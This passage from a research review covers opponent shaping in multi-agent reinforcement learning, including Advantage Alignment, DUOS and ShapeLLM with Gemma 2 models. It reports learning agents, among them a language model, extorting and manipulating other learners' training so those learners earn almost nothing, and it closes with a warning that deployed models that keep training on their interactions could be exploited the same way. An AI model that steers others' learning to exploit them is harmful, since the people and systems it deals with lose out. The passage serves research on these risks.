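At the default setting ($\alpha=1$), the game did not behave like the social dilemma it resembles, because mitigation was too ineffective for cooperation to increase total wealth. Total wealth was about the same when investors cared only about profit and when they cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores. With one company and one investor, where private and public interests coincide, the company began to mitigate substantially only when $\alpha$ reached about 30. Duque and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 70 for the full game, and total wealth was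 then higher when investors cared about environmental scores.

With several co-players, the modified advantage multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of all the others' current advantages. In the adjusted game, agents trained this way reached the highest total wealth. They spent significantly less on mitigation than the PPO agents with environmental incentives, yet ended with the same climate risk. The simulation's original constants were set so that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take 2.3 trillion a year. At $\alpha=70$ each dollar counts 70 times as much, so the result is about learning in a social dilemma, not the economics of climate policy.

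### Advantage Alignment for language models

The Advantage Alignment formula uses only the gradient of the agent's own log-probabilities, which policy-gradient training of a language model already computes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method for this reason, and because it had worked in games with complex observations. The aim was to train models that cooperate but are hard to exploit. As in the smaller games, a model whose recent advantages have been mostly negative receives an update that works against its co-player's interests. Such retaliation would serve no purpose in the teams of language models trained with counterfactual credit, because all the models in a team work for the same reward.

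### Reproduction failures

Before their 2026 tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether each method reproduced its own paper's results, using criteria they had written down in advance. LOQA reproduced the tit-for-tat-like policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, three with the usual payoffs and three with 1.5 added to every payoff. Lee and colleagues excluded both methods.

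The two failures differ in strength as evidence. The LOQA check could follow the original closely because the code and the random seeds for both games were public. The LOQA paper also reports that after enough training, the agents always cooperate with each other, stop seeing defections and gradually become less likely to retaliate. The result may therefore depend on when training stops, and the paper gives the training length as 4,500 iterations in one place and 7,000 in another.

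The Advantage Alignment paper does not give the payoffs it used for the prisoner's dilemma, and no code for that game was available. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code, which had mostly failed the check. All these checks concern the prisoner's dilemma, so the results in the Coin Game and Commons Harvest remain untested.

### Random strategies and adaptation within an episode

Estimating a co-player's advantage requires knowing its rewards. Weis and colleagues found that ordinary learners can reach cooperation without knowing co-players' rewards or modeling how they learn. They used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, -1, 2 and 0 and episodes of 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed memory-one strategy, whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn uniformly at random. The agents were not told which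 type they faced and had to work it out from play, using recurrent networks that could remember the whole episode.

They tried two training methods. One was plain actor-critic learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next observation, reward and action. At each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value $\hat Q$ of each action. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to

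$$p(a\mid x)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(x,a)},$$

where $x$ is the history and $p$ is the network's prediction of its own next action. This resembles the policy that LOQA assumes co-players have, but here it is how the agent acts.

Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate, on average over ten runs. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the training setup at a time. Agents that trained only with other learning agents ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told their co-player's identity at the start of each episode, along with the exact strategy of any fixed co-player. Training with co-players that use random strategies is therefore not enough, because the agents must also have a reason to infer, during play, whom they are facing.

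Weis and colleagues explain the result with a chain of steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. An agent that trained only against random strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy and switch to the best reply within the episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with actor-critic learning.
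3. They paired two of these extorting agents and let both continue to learn. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then, as the weights changed, from one episode to the next.

The last step is the mechanism that Meulemans and colleagues had described, except that adaptation during an episode replaces a naive learner's updates. The same agent can be extorted because its memory adapts quickly, and can learn to extort others because its weights change slowly.

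The agent learns from the random strategies to check whether cooperating increases its reward and to respond accordingly, and an extorter can exploit this check. The random strategies do not teach cooperation directly, because few of them reciprocate enough to make it worthwhile.

The evidence covers one game with two players and small networks. The actor-critic version was less reliable than the main result suggests. In the third step, some pairs of agents moved towards cooperation and then fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models, which already adapt to what they read and train on varied data, might come to cooperate in the same way, but did not test any. A designer must still choose the mix of co-players, although random fixed strategies are easier to supply than a population of naive learners.

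### DUOS: learning the update rule

The methods so far start from a known update, such as the policy gradient, and modify it by hand or train the agent in a special environment. Lee and colleagues' Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS) learns the update itself. After every match, a network receives a summary of how often each outcome occurred, how the co-player responded to it, and what the agent earned, along with the agent's own payoffs and current policy. It returns five numbers, the changes to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes. The policy is a separate network that starts at random in each new pairing, so anything the agent learns during a pairing comes from the rule.

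The training applies the policy gradient theorem one level up. An update takes the place of an action, and the sequence of up to 100 matches with one co-player takes the place of an episode. During training, Lee and colleagues add random noise to each update and estimate the gradient as

$$(G_k-b_k)\,\nabla_\eta\log\bar\pi_\eta(\tilde y_k\mid\mathcal H_k).$$

Here $\eta$ denotes the rule's weights, $\tilde y_k$ is the noisy update after match $k$, and $\mathcal H_k$ is the history so far. $G_k$ is a weighted sum of the values of the agent's later policies, and the baseline $b_k$ is the average of that sum over three other runs from the same starting policies. The co-player's learning rule does not appear in the derivative, as in COALA-PG. The agent does not need the co-player's rewards, policy or learning rule when it plays.

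In the first stage, 40% of the training was against a naive learner, 40% against a copy of the same rule, and the rest against strategies that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. A second stage added opponents trained specifically to exploit the current rule. This reduced the most a new exploiter could gain in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. The smaller drop in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.106 to 0.078, was within the noise.

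### What the learned rule does

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the cooperator, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a single fixed policy could explain this result by taking the policy DUOS had reached after its last match and using it unchanged from the first match onwards. The same naive learner then ended at 14.1% cooperation, and DUOS's reward over the 50 matches fell from 3.96 to 1.42 per round. The naive learner therefore learned to cooperate because of the way DUOS changed its policy over time, first making cooperation worthwhile and then withdrawing its own cooperation.

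The results against other methods in the tournament show a less aggressive side:

| Co-player | DUOS's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA, with opponent modelling | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| POLA, with opponent modelling | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |

DUOS had the highest average, 2.18, although it earned less than its co-player in six of eight pairings. Its lead does not depend on exploiting the naive learner, since without that pairing DUOS averages 1.93 and LOLA, the runner-up, 1.83. Across five games, DUOS had the best normalised average, 0.815 against 0.713 for Shaper, but it came first only in the prisoner's dilemma.

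Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end, and agents from separate training runs did about as well together. But this cooperation is weak evidence about self-interested learners, because when Lee and colleagues trained agents against copies, they credited both with the average of their two returns. This turns that part of the training into a shared-reward game, in which a rule gains nothing by exploiting its copy. They argue that averaging is legitimate because both copies use the same rule and the game is symmetric, so each copy can expect to earn the average anyway.

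The DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma also played Chicken without retraining. Neither it nor M-FOS swerved, so the two crashed repeatedly and DUOS earned 0.11 per round. A DUOS rule trained on Chicken swerved and earned 0.98 against M-FOS, while M-FOS earned about 3.87. Swerving raised DUOS's overall Chicken score from 1.81 to 2.11 when Shaper was not among the opponents, but it made DUOS far easier to exploit.

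DUOS learned no shaping in the Coin Game. The game has too many states to change the log-odds separately in each one, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule. For each of nine situations, defined by which coins the players last took, the network output a multiplier between -1 and 1 for the REINFORCE step. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1.00, which made the rule almost the same as plain REINFORCE. DUOS came third of five. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rule, which can only rescale an existing gradient.

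### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can steer what another learns. Both players were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained with PPO, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". Their method, ShapeLLM, follows Shaper but replaces the recurrent memory with text in the shaping agent's prompt, which gives the last outcome and a count of all earlier outcomes in the trial. The co-player learns after every 20-round episode. The shaping agent updates only after five episodes and aims to maximise its total reward across all five.

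Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. A shaping agent paired with an ordinary learner earned 3.96, and the ordinary learner earned 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the test with co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaping agents averaged 3.97, close to the maximum of 4, and the co-players earned between 0.01 and 0.07. In matching pennies, the shaping agent won almost every round. In a separate test, giving an ordinary learner a longer record of play did not produce these results.

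This goes beyond extortion, because the co-player could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues do not explain why it failed to learn this. A possible reason is that it defected too rarely. Each of its updates used 100 rounds, so a policy that defects less than 1% of the time produces fewer than one defection per update on average. Without defections, the policy gradient gives the co-player almost no evidence that defecting earns more. The training curves fit this explanation, since the shaping agent reduced its cooperation in stages and cooperated for longer with co-players that had started out less cooperative.

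LOLA had raised the hope that agents which account for each other's learning would escape mutual defection. Two LOLA agents do cooperate, and even a naive learner paired with a LOLA agent did better than under mutual defection. Naive learners did worse against methods that look further ahead. A naive learner scored 0.90 against DUOS and 0.10 against ShapeLLM, both below the 1 it could have guaranteed itself, and M-FOS had produced a similar result. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, extortion gave way to cooperation because both agents could extort and both kept learning.

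Garcia Segura and colleagues also produced cooperation with a single shaping agent, but in games where cooperation served that agent's interest. In Stag Hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With one shaping agent, both players learned to hunt stags and earned 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers changed the shaping agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The pair then cooperated, and the co-player, whose payoffs were unchanged, earned 2.86 instead of 1.

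Giving the shaping agent the sum of both players' payoffs did not work as well. Cooperating then became its best choice whatever the co-player did, so in equilibrium the shaping agent would cooperate and the co-player would defect.

The experiments used one small model and two-action games, with no conversation between the players. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that language could change the results, for example if agents negotiated before they moved. They also warn that opponents could exploit deployed models in the same way if those models keep training on their own interactions, even without access to the models' weights or training.
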